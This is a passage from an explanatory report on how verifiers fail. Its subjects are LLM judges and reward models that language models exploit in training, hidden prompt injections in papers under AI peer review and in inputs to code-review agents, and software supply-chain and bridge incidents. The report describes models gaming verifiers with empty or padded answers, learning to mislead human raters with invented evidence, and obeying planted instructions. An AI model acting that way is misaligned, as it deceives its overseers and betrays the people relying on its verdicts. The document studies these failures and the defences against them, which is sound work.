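These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. It is more informative that the rates did not track ordinary accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were both about 94% accurate on a standard benchmark of real answers, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted the empty responses more than four times as often.

Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge after adding 20,000 opening sentences labelled "wrong" to its 160,000 training examples. It still agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. Other remedies were less reliable. Having a judge reason first and taking the majority vote of five attempts lowered the average false-positive rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised it for the 7B version from 12.6% to 40.4%. Showing the judge only the response and the correct answer, without the question, cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate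 on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and judges often need to see such questions.

Zhao and colleagues did not train a new model against their repaired judge, but Li, Wu and Liu (2025) did so with a different judge, Qwen3-30B, in *AdvJudge-Zero*. They trained a very small model on mathematics problems and counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Before the judge was repaired, five of ten runs collapsed on the MATH problem set and three of ten on GSM8K, an easier one. Most of the false accepts were completely empty answers. After the researchers fine-tuned the judge on misleading responses labelled as wrong, none of the 20 runs collapsed. On MATH, average false accepts fell from 655 to 42 and the model's true accuracy rose from 15.4% to 19.0%.

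The hardened judge still has weaknesses. Two of the ten MATH runs that used it drifted towards very short outputs. Gupta and Joshi report that a fresh search found responses that got past the study's hardened judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The model being trained also had only half a billion parameters. In three runs with a 7B model and the original judge, the number of false accepts ranged from 96 to 191. The stronger model solved more problems honestly and exploited the judge less, but still exploited it.

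### Predicting which errors will spread

Work from autumn 2026 tries to identify dangerous errors before they dominate a training run. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can check a model's reasons exactly. A rule book determines whether a software agent's action is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the tool the agent is trying to use and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can work out which features determine each decision. The model has to state the decision and cite those features, and an exact score penalises it for leaving any out or citing unnecessary ones.

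The researchers then trained a model on weaker verifiers. One checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize extra ones. The model began padding its explanations, citing eight features in one case where three mattered. This verifier's score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score instead raised the exact score to 0.871. Another verifier checked only the decision. Nearly every answer passed, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

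Before training, the team had shown each verifier pairs of prepared explanations and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The verifier that ignored padding did so 21% of the time, and the one that checked only decisions did no better than chance. Combined with whether the verifier scored too high or too low overall and how often everything passed in a short trial, this measure predicted the type of failure, but it did not reliably predict the amount of damage. The verifier that ignored padding made the model less faithful in all ten replication runs, clearly so in seven, but the size of the loss varied. Such an audit also needs examples of known quality.

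An error is more likely to spread during training if the verifier accepts the same wrong answer on many problems. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed this with a tiny model and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The verifier always accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer per problem, so its false-accept rate stayed constant. The experiment varied only how many problems shared a wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training cut this to 2.5%, because the model kept giving that answer to other problems and losing reward for it. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the model never lost reward for repeating it, and the figure ended at 16% on average.

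The ten runs behind that average ranged from 2% to 56%, and half ended below the original 13%. At a higher learning rate, all ten runs strongly amplified the shared error. Two patches to the verifier that removed the same number of errors led to models whose accuracy differed by up to 38 points, depending on whether the patches removed mistakes that the model repeated across problems.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that developers cannot detect exploitation of a verifier from the training record alone. Two worlds could have the same verifier, with every accepted answer right in one and some accepted answers wrong in the other. Because the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, training produces the same answers, scores and model, and no monitor with access only to this record can tell the worlds apart. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record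 can guarantee fewer accepted errors without the risk of also rejecting right answers. The proof does not apply to a person who reads the outputs and sees that they are blank, because that person uses knowledge that is not built into the verifier.

Moya and colleagues therefore add audits that check whether some of the accepted answers are correct, and use the results to train the model away from errors. In their tests, which included a language model, this reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy. The method works only if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the faulty reward. The choice of what to audit can also matter. In a related experiment by Gupta and Joshi, models trained on their own majority answers. Supplying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they picked them at random.

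### Why some studies find noise harmless

Several studies have found that models can learn from very unreliable verdicts. In a study by Lv and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test when the verdicts on 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% when all verdicts were correct. With a and b both at 0.4, J is 0.2, so the noise model predicts slower learning rather than failure. When 50% were reversed, making J zero, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing. Plesner and colleagues reversed whole groups of verdicts on up to 15% of problems, found that performance fell by less than two points, and concluded that an imperfect verifier is "good enough".

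Zhu and Kang reached the opposite conclusion, that noisy data is destructive, but they studied a different kind of noise. They replaced correct answers in the answer key with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give, which lowered its score by 1.5 to 9.8 points, depending on how many they replaced. These errors rewarded habits the model already had, whereas random reversals give it no habit to learn. With the most damaging errors, such as accepting "Thought process:" as a correct answer, a single habit works on every problem.

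This also explains why a real flaw may do little harm. In one experiment from the same survey, programming tests that let some wrong programs through inflated the training score by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems barely changed and the false accepts did not increase over 800 steps. Gaps in tests tend to differ from problem to problem, so a wrong program that passes one set of tests usually does not help on other problems. This fits the multiplication experiment, and differences of this kind may explain the conflicting results, according to the paper on that experiment.

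The tolerance results warrant some caution. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed only 30% of verdicts, although J was 0.4, and the noise model does not explain that. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Some Qwen models improve under almost any reward. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One contested explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the test before. It could reconstruct the rest of more than half of the problems when given the first 60% of each.

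### Choosing an answer without training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged, sample answers until the verifier accepts one, and use that. If the solver is right with probability s, the share of accepted answers that are right is

s(1 − b) / (s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a).

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the solver is right 20% of the time, then out of 100 attempts the verifier accepts 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so 83% of accepted answers are right. If the solver is right only 1% of the time, the verifier accepts 1 right answer and about 5 wrong ones, so only 17% of accepted answers are right. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are right.

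Resampling can make accepted answers less trustworthy when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose half the problems are of the 20% kind and half are of the 1% kind. With one attempt at each problem, about 70% of accepted answers are right, because the hard problems rarely produce an accepted answer. If the developer keeps trying until every problem has an accepted answer, the share drops to 50%, because every hard problem now contributes an answer and most of those are wrong. Telling the verifier's users how many attempts each answer took would help them spot these cases.

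A fixed 5% is also optimistic. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no correct answer to compare against. Its false-accept rate rose from 32% to 83% as the solver became stronger and made more convincing mistakes. It also rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% for the easiest quarter. They also cite a theoretical result that the accuracy reachable by resampling depends on how the verifier behaves when it is strict enough to accept almost no wrong answers, and that tests with only a few samples cannot predict this.

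The direct fix is a verifier with a much lower false-accept rate. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) compared two verifiers on 450 hand-labelled runs of AI agents carrying out tasks in simulated phone apps. When a language model alone judged the runs, only 53% of those it accepted were correct. The other verifier, which checked names and numbers exactly and used a language model only for free text, reached 99% and also accepted more of the successful runs. It needed people to write out the required actions for every task in advance. The 99% would also be lower for agents that usually fail, because it depends on how often the agents succeed.

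### Training against human raters

Before RLVR became common, developers relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the predictions serve as the reward. Human raters can also make errors that a model learns to exploit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), people had three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models convinced these raters more often but were no more accurate. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems.

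Without being trained to deceive, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters tended to try. The raters worked under time pressure, so the figures don't apply to careful experts with ample time, but many commercial raters also work quickly. A similar problem appeared in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The company believed that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

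One way to make raters more reliable is to give them an AI critic that points out mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that these critics caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a rater who would otherwise have judged correctly. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms.

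More capable raters can still be fooled. In a 2026 experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers replaced simple AI judges with judges that reasoned before scoring. The trained model learned to write answers that fooled both those judges and the stronger one the researchers used to measure its true quality. The model won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

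## Attacks through the material a verifier reads and the access it holds

A person who can write instructions into the document under review may need only one attempt to find a judge's weakness, while a model in training may need thousands. A verifier can't avoid this risk by refusing to open suspicious material, because its job is to examine claims from people the relying party doesn't trust. Many verifiers also hold things those people lack, such as publishing passwords, a customer's private code or full control of a computer. An attacker can therefore use submitted material to change the verifier's verdict, steal its access or stop it from working.

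### Instructions hidden in research papers

A language model that judges a document receives the document and the developer's instructions as one sequence of text. Labels mark where each part begins, and training makes the model tend to obey the developer rather than the document, but doesn't guarantee it. A well-written database program sends a customer's name to the database separately from the command, so the name can't act as a command. A language model has no such separate channel, so a sentence in the document that looks like an instruction may change what the model does. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

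In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding such instructions in their manuscripts, hoping that reviewers would give the papers to a language model. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) examines 18 of these manuscripts, whose hidden text ranged from simple demands for praise to detailed outlines for the review. Lin rejects the defence that the text was a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors and a neutral instruction would catch such reviewers just as well. The number of cases is unknown, since authors can delete the text before they publish.

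These early attempts may have achieved little. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested two papers and found that the model already rated them 8 or above without any hidden text. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which ten models reviewed 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Each paper carried hidden praise, hidden criticism or neither. The table gives the share of papers that each of five models rated positively. Human reviewers had given positive ratings 43% of the time.

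| Model | No hidden text | Hidden praise | Hidden criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |

Most of the models already rated nearly every paper highly, so hidden praise could not raise their ratings much. Hidden criticism had a much clearer effect. Llama and two other models barely reacted to either, but they also gave ratings that did not exist on the form in 56% to 70% of their reviews. The hidden instructions probably had little effect on them because they were bad at following instructions in general.

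Some later models resist without this handicap. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers, using an altered font that showed human readers ordinary wording while software extracted an instruction. Of the papers that Gemini 3 Flash had scored below 8 out of 10, 63% to 69%, depending on the conference, reached 8 or more once the instruction was present. For GPT-5.4, the figure was only 0.3% to 4.9%. The two groups of papers differ, because GPT-5.4 was a harsher reviewer and scored almost everything below 8, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

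It is less clear whether hidden text changes what a review says about a paper. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found a modest rise in scores and hardly any change in content. Li and colleagues found fewer criticisms in 31% to 50% of Gemini 3 Flash's reviews. But GPT-5.4 also made fewer criticisms in about a third of its reviews, even though its scores hardly moved, so some of the reduction may be ordinary variation between reviews.

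A small average change in score can also hide large changes for individual papers. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested review systems on manipulated papers, and the score changes for the system with the smallest average change had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Another system seemed stable mainly because it scored nearly every paper between 4 and 6, which makes it hard to manipulate but also not very useful as a reviewer.

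### What the conferences did

ICLR's 2026 rules class hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. ICML, another large AI conference, used such instructions itself to catch reviewers who broke its rules on using language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers put an invisible instruction into every submitted paper, asking any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion.

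The organisers found evidence of AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked each of these reviews. Of the 506 reviewers responsible, 398 had to review because they had submitted papers of their own, and ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them. The real number of violations was probably higher, since the method was public for most of the review period and mainly catches people who paste in a model's output unread.

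Most leading models followed ICML's instruction more than 80% of the time in tests before the deadline. This is consistent with GPT-5.4's resistance because a request to use two odd phrases conflicts less openly with the reviewer's task than a demand for a high score, so a model may obey the first and ignore the second. Resistance to one kind of hidden instruction is therefore poor evidence of resistance to others. ICML's method will stop working if developers succeed in making models ignore such text. One critic told The Transmitter (2026) that hidden prompts are a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved, while Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported overwhelming support from researchers.

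### Files with two readings

Hidden text works because software reads something that a person doesn't see. Keuper found that PDF text extractors kept invisible text, while a tool that worked from an image of the page missed it. Working from images gives the model the same page a human reader sees and should also defeat the altered font, though the model could still obey a visible instruction.

Software packages can create the same mismatch. An attacker can build a ZIP archive that different programs unpack differently, so a scanner could approve one set of files while the user installs another. PyPI, the main public library of Python software, began rejecting such archives after the discovery in 2025 that uv, a popular installer, unpacked archives differently from many other installers. PyPI found no evidence that anyone had used the trick there.

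### Material that takes over the verifier

A file can also take control of the scanner that reads it. Antivirus programs must unpack dozens of file formats, and a mistake in the unpacking code can let a specially made file run commands with the program's rights. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, reported such flaws in Symantec's products. On Windows, the scanner unpacked some files inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, and it examined incoming email automatically. An attacker could take over a computer by sending a message that nobody opened, whereas the same computer without the scanner would only have stored the file.

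Services that use AI to review code have similar problems, but attackers are usually after a password or key. In August 2025 Kudelski Security described how its researchers had taken control of a server at CodeRabbit, which reviews proposed changes to customers' code. They submitted a change with a settings file that made one of the service's conventional checking tools run the researchers' code. The server held a key that gave write access to about a million repositories. CodeRabbit fixed the fault within hours of hearing about it.

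That attack did not involve the language model, but attackers can also get in through the model. In December 2025 Aikido Security reported that companies were using AI agents to sort bug reports and review code. The companies inserted outsiders' text into the agents' prompts and gave the agents privileged access, so someone could file a bug report that told the agent to reveal a secret or change the code. Aikido found at least five Fortune 500 companies with this setup. Because these agents can act on what they read, such an attack can do much more harm than producing an undeserved good review.

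### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers took over Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and stole its users' passwords. Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many programmers run it inside a build system, which automatically tests and publishes new versions of their software and so needs the passwords to publish them.

The attack began in Trivy's build system. According to the security company Snyk, an automated job there had been opening code proposed by outsiders since October 2025, while it had access to the project's secrets. A tool from another company flagged the job on 29 November, but the job stayed in place. On 28 February 2026 an attacker used it to steal an access token (a password for programs) that at least 33 of Aqua's automated jobs relied on.

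Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the company replaced its passwords and tokens on 1 March but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the ones it had missed to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for the component that runs Trivy on GitHub's build servers, so that customers who asked for an old, trusted version got the attackers' code. This code collected passwords and keys, sent them to the attackers and then ran the real scan, so customers saw the output they expected.

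One customer was LiteLLM, a library that lets programmers use many companies' AI models through a single interface. Its build system installed Trivy without specifying a fixed version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, identify two other mistakes by their company: all the steps in the build system shared one environment, and that environment contained permanent passwords for publishing LiteLLM. The compromised scanner could therefore read those passwords, although a security scan doesn't need them. On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, which again searched for passwords and keys. The attack was discovered when the package crashed inside a code editor, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026).

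### Exposure and confirmed harm

Download estimates vary widely, mostly because sources disagree about how long the packages were available. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites another analyst's count of 46,996 over 46 minutes, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the period at about 40 minutes. The two counts work out to fairly similar rates, roughly 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute. Neither is a count of victims, since one company's build system can download the same package many times in a day.

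In August, Hudson Rock (2026), a company that tracks stolen data, analysed an archive of 433,909 files taken in the attack. It linked 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 company domains. CloudSEK, another company, counted about 2,500 organisations. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* also mentions more than 430,000 affected build pipelines, but that appears to be the number of files. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) warns that CloudSEK's totals are "not a victim count". They cover organisations whose secrets the attackers may have had, whether or not the attackers entered their systems.

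The best-documented victim, the European Commission, was attacked directly through Trivy. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the compromised scanner to steal a key to the Commission's cloud account. They stole it on 19 March, five days before the malicious LiteLLM packages existed, and the Commission received its first alerts on 24 March. The attackers copied about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, and a criminal group published it on 28 March. Hudson Rock reports that the AI company Mercor, a LiteLLM user, has publicly confirmed that the attack affected it.

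LiteLLM suffered another compromise, unrelated to Trivy, on 21 October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's own analysis, which traces the compromise to a key that somebody had published by mistake in May. Staff noticed and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. The key gave access to an experimental platform for AI agents, where the attacker found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's code repositories. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but a much weaker one would have been enough. The malicious version of LiteLLM received about 49,000 downloads.

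LiteLLM had tightened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed releases and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. But that week, the company had temporarily let other engineers publish so they could deliver fixes every day. The attacker used one engineer's account to start the release and another's to approve it. Like Aqua in March, LiteLLM had discovered a leak in time but failed to cancel everything the leak exposed.

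### A faulty update that passed its check

A verifier with extensive rights can do great damage without any attacker. CrowdStrike's Falcon software, which watches for attacks, runs inside the Windows kernel, where a serious error stops the whole computer. The company regularly sends it files describing new threats, and a program called the Content Validator checks each file before release. CrowdStrike (2024) reports that a bug in the validator let a faulty file through on 19 July 2024.

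CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) says the crash occurred because Falcon expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21, so the software tried to read memory beyond the end of its list. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows computers repeatedly crashed and restarted. About 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The company and an outside reviewer concluded that an attacker could not have exploited the bug.

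CrowdStrike had relied on the validator instead of other checks. It had stress-tested the general type of update in March 2024, and four earlier files of that type had worked. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024) quotes the company's explanation that it released the July files partly because of "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". Sending the file to a few computers first would have revealed the fault, because it crashed machines almost at once. The company later promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over when they arrive.

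### False rejects on purpose

An attacker may want a verifier to reject true claims. A simple example is a website that locks an account after several wrong passwords. This stops people from guessing passwords, but anyone who knows a username can lock out the account's owner by repeatedly entering wrong ones. The lock works as designed, but during such an attack the site would be easier to use without it.

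Attackers can also make AI safety filters block harmless requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short, harmless-looking text that makes a filter classify whatever accompanies it as dangerous. With about 30 characters, they could make Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, block more than 97% of users' requests. The attacker must first get the text into those requests, for example by altering a template that a company's staff all use. Similarly, a rival who wanted to hide criticism in a research paper would need to change the copy that the reviewer receives.

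Faster responses to genuine attacks can also make it easier to get legitimate software removed. PyPI gives extra weight to malware reports from trusted people, and when the reports carry enough weight, it takes the package offline without waiting for staff. The system removed a malicious version of the telnyx package, which came from the same campaign as the LiteLLM attack. An attacker who took over trusted reporters' accounts might use it to remove a legitimate package. A temporary removal is much easier to undo than the theft of a password, so the risk seems worth taking if staff can restore packages quickly.

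### Limiting access and isolating the verifier

The surest way to protect passwords from a compromised scanner is to keep them out of its environment. After the March attack, LiteLLM moved its tests, security scans and publishing steps into separate environments. It also began replacing permanent publishing passwords with temporary ones that a build system obtains for a single release, so a thief could use a stolen password only for a short time. The key stolen from the Commission also gave control over other cloud accounts. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had used that control, but a key with that much access should not have been in a scanner's environment.

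Isolation also appears to have protected Aqua's commercial version of Trivy. The company builds it outside GitHub, with separate passwords, and adds changes from the open-source version only after a delay and a security review. Aqua says it has found no sign that the attack reached the commercial product.

Neither measure makes the verdict reliable. An isolated scanner with no passwords can still report that a dangerous program is safe, and a sandboxed language model can still follow a hidden instruction. Restricting access limits the harm from a takeover to false verdicts, which is much better than losing control of the build system, but the verifier itself still needs to be harder to fool.

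### Fixed versions and delayed updates

Pinning every component to a fixed version prevents a build system from automatically installing a malicious new release. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, escaped the March attack because its components were pinned. The analyst whom Willison cites found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had no pin that would have kept out the malicious versions. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whichever version was latest.

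A version number is not always enough to identify a component, as the redirected Trivy labels showed. GitHub even displayed an "Immutable" badge beside those labels. Aqua Security recommends identifying such components by a cryptographic fingerprint of their contents, which changes if anyone alters the code.

But pinned software doesn't receive fixes automatically either, and an old verifier may contain flaws that attackers already know about, like the outdated Lean checkers that still accept the false Collatz proof. PyPI suggests a compromise in which installers ignore any release less than, say, three days old. That would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM packages from March and October, which PyPI withdrew within hours. But a delay helps only if somebody examines new releases in the meantime, and it is dangerous when a release fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. Two popular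 update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, therefore exempt security updates from the delay by default.

### Whether to block or allow when a verifier fails

A relying party must also decide what happens to claims when the verifier is unavailable. Suppose a share p of the waiting claims are false. Each false claim that gets through costs L, and each true claim held up costs D. Blocking everything is cheaper than allowing everything when

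pL > (1 − p)D.

If one software update in 1,000 is malicious and would do $1 million of damage, allowing an update costs $1,000 on average. Blocking it is cheaper if the delay costs $100, but not if the delay costs $5,000, as it might when a hospital is waiting for a repair.

The usual value of p can be badly wrong during an outage. If the relying party allows everything when the verifier fails, attackers have a reason to crash the verifier and submit false claims while it is down, which raises p. If the relying party blocks everything, attackers can easily stop its business by crashing the verifier. The choice between allowing and blocking should therefore depend on who could cause an outage and what they would gain, as well as on the average costs.

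For software, a company can often do better than either by running the last version that passed its checks and holding back only new ones. A broken scanner then delays releases without interrupting the service. Falcon could have ignored the faulty file and kept using its previous rules. This doesn't work for a claim with no earlier approved version, such as a driver's licence that a rental clerk has never seen before.

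## False evidence and stolen signing keys

A verifier signs an attestation with a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that this exact text was signed with the private key. That check is extremely hard to fool, but it does not show whether the text is true. An attacker can therefore feed false evidence to an honest verifier, as thieves did in the KelpDAO case, or gain the use of its key and sign anything, as an intruder did at the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011.

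### How one signature released $292 million

KelpDAO accepts ether deposits and gives depositors a token called rsETH. To move rsETH between blockchains, an owner locks it on the first one and a program on the second releases the same amount. That program can't read the first blockchain, so a verifier must confirm the lock. LayerZero calls its verifiers "decentralized verifier networks", although LayerZero alone ran the one KelpDAO used. The verifier's servers look for the transaction on the first blockchain, wait until it is unlikely to be reversed, and sign a message confirming the lock. The receiving program checks the signatures against a list of approved signers before releasing the tokens.

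The servers read blockchain data from other computers, called RPC nodes. LayerZero ran some of these nodes itself and also used outside providers. According to LayerZero's incident report, the attack began on 6 March 2026, when somebody tricked one of its developers into downloading code containing malware. The malware collected the session keys that kept the developer logged in. From 30 March the attackers used those keys to explore LayerZero's cloud systems, and by 18 April they had altered the running software on two nodes in separate regions. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, the security companies LayerZero hired to investigate, attribute the attack to North Korea with high confidence.

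The altered nodes sent false answers only to the verifier. LayerZero's monitoring tools received correct answers, so the staff saw nothing unusual. The attackers had not altered the outside providers' nodes, so at 16:30 UTC on 18 April they began flooding those providers with traffic. LayerZero's software responded to the outage by relying on the internal nodes alone. These reported that somebody had locked 116,500 rsETH on a blockchain called Unichain, although no such transaction existed. The verifier signed the message, and at 17:35 the program on Ethereum released the tokens, worth about $292 million.

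Several safeguards worked as designed but did not stop the attack. LayerZero's investigators found no evidence that the attackers had stolen a signing key, and the receiving program correctly confirmed that the signatures were genuine. The waiting period did not help because the nodes reported a fake transaction that already looked settled. OpenZeppelin, a company that sells security reviews, points out that an ordinary audit of KelpDAO's code would not have covered the verifier settings or the nodes.

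The loss spread to people who had no say in those settings. The thieves deposited 89,567 of the stolen tokens with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed about $190 million in ether against them. OpenZeppelin estimated Aave's resulting bad debt at $123 million to $230 million, depending on how Aave shared out the losses.

KelpDAO noticed the theft and paused its programs within the hour. *North Korea's Lazarus APT stole $290M from Kelp DAO* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the pause stopped an attempt to take another 40,000 rsETH, worth about $95 million. According to *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* (yyctrader), KelpDAO later said the pause had stopped two more forged transfers totalling over $100 million, both of which LayerZero's verifier had already signed. On either account, KelpDAO prevented another large loss by continuing to watch after it had accepted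 the verifier's verdict.

### Who chose a single verifier

LayerZero lets each application decide how many verifiers must approve a message, and KelpDAO's bridge required one. The day after the theft, LayerZero blamed this setting in its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) and accused KelpDAO of ignoring repeated advice to use several verifiers. In its full report a month later, LayerZero added that KelpDAO had itself lowered the requirement from two verifiers to one.

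KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's default and that LayerZero's staff had approved it in private messages. It also cited public data showing that about 47% of 2,665 active applications used just one verifier. LayerZero denies that a single verifier was the default. According to Parameter, the company says that nearly all routes start with several verifiers, and that where a template lists only one, the entry is a dummy that rejects every message until the developer replaces it. Parameter also reports that Sujith Somraaj, a security specialist who had audited LayerZero, described the same attack method to the company before the theft and that LayerZero dismissed his report.

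LayerZero (2026) conceded part of the argument on 8 May, writing that it "made a mistake" by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. The Block's *KelpDAO sues LayerZero, claims it endorsed setup used in $292 million rsETH* (2026) reports that the company behind KelpDAO sued LayerZero and its co-founder Bryan Pellegrino in British Columbia in September for negligence, negligent misrepresentation and defamation. The company claims that LayerZero wrote in February 2024 that there was "no problem" with the default, told KelpDAO in March to copy another bridge's single-verifier setting, and had warned a different customer about the risks of default settings. Pellegrino calls the lawsuit "meritless".

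These accounts are partly compatible, since KelpDAO could have changed the setting on LayerZero's advice. The court may settle who was negligent, but the 47% figure suggests the problem went well beyond one careless customer. LayerZero was best placed to see how often its verifier was working alone, and it admits it didn't check. It now refuses to sign for any application that requires no other verifier, and it is raising its defaults to at least three verifiers. A second verifier with its own data sources would have forced the attackers to deceive both at once.

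### Independent sources of data

LayerZero already had independent data sources before the theft, but when the outside providers stopped responding, its verifier accepted the remaining nodes' data. A safer rule requires a fixed number of sources to agree and doesn't lower that number when some fail to respond. But two poisoned nodes would still satisfy a rule that required any two out of three, so the required sources must include some that a single intruder is unlikely to control. LayerZero's new rule requires agreement among sources from different providers, hosting environments and regions.

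Under such a rule, flooding the outside providers would only have halted transfers. A halt of an hour or two seems acceptable for a bridge holding hundreds of millions of dollars.

Better monitoring might also have exposed the attack. LayerZero's tools sent their own queries to the nodes, so they could not check whether the verifier was receiving the same answers. A useful monitor would compare the data the verifier received with what other observers see, and LayerZero is now developing one. OpenZeppelin passes on similar advice from SEAL 911, an emergency response group for blockchain thefts, to treat any mismatch between sources as a possible attack.

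### DigiNotar and the false Google certificate

KelpDAO's bridge named the verifier it trusted, whereas web browsers trust hundreds of verifiers on behalf of their users. When a browser opens a secure connection, the website sends it a certificate, which is a statement that a particular public key belongs to that web address. A company or public body called a certificate authority signs the certificate, and the browser checks the signature against a built-in list of authorities. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, put the number of authorities on that list at about 600 in 2011. Any of them could vouch for any website, so people using Google depended on DigiNotar, one of those authorities, even if they had never heard of it.

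*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report on the breach for the Dutch government, found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the protected network on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The intruder controlled all eight servers that managed certificates. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware device and activated them with smartcards, but once a key was active, the intruder could have the device sign with it without copying it. Logs from some servers show that they were automatically signing lists of cancelled certificates, which they could do only with an active key. This routine, meant to protect users, may therefore have kept the keys available to the intruder.

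DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, after staff repaired a broken daily test that compared certificates with office records. It revoked the ones it found and by the end of the month believed it had contained the breach, but it had missed a certificate that covered every google.com address. For weeks, attackers used this certificate to pose as Google and intercept traffic, which may have exposed users' messages and passwords. The attack was exposed on 28 August, when a Gmail user with an Iranian internet provider reported on a Google forum that the Chrome browser had displayed a warning. Chrome applied an extra check to Google's own certificates, so it didn't rely on DigiNotar's signature alone.

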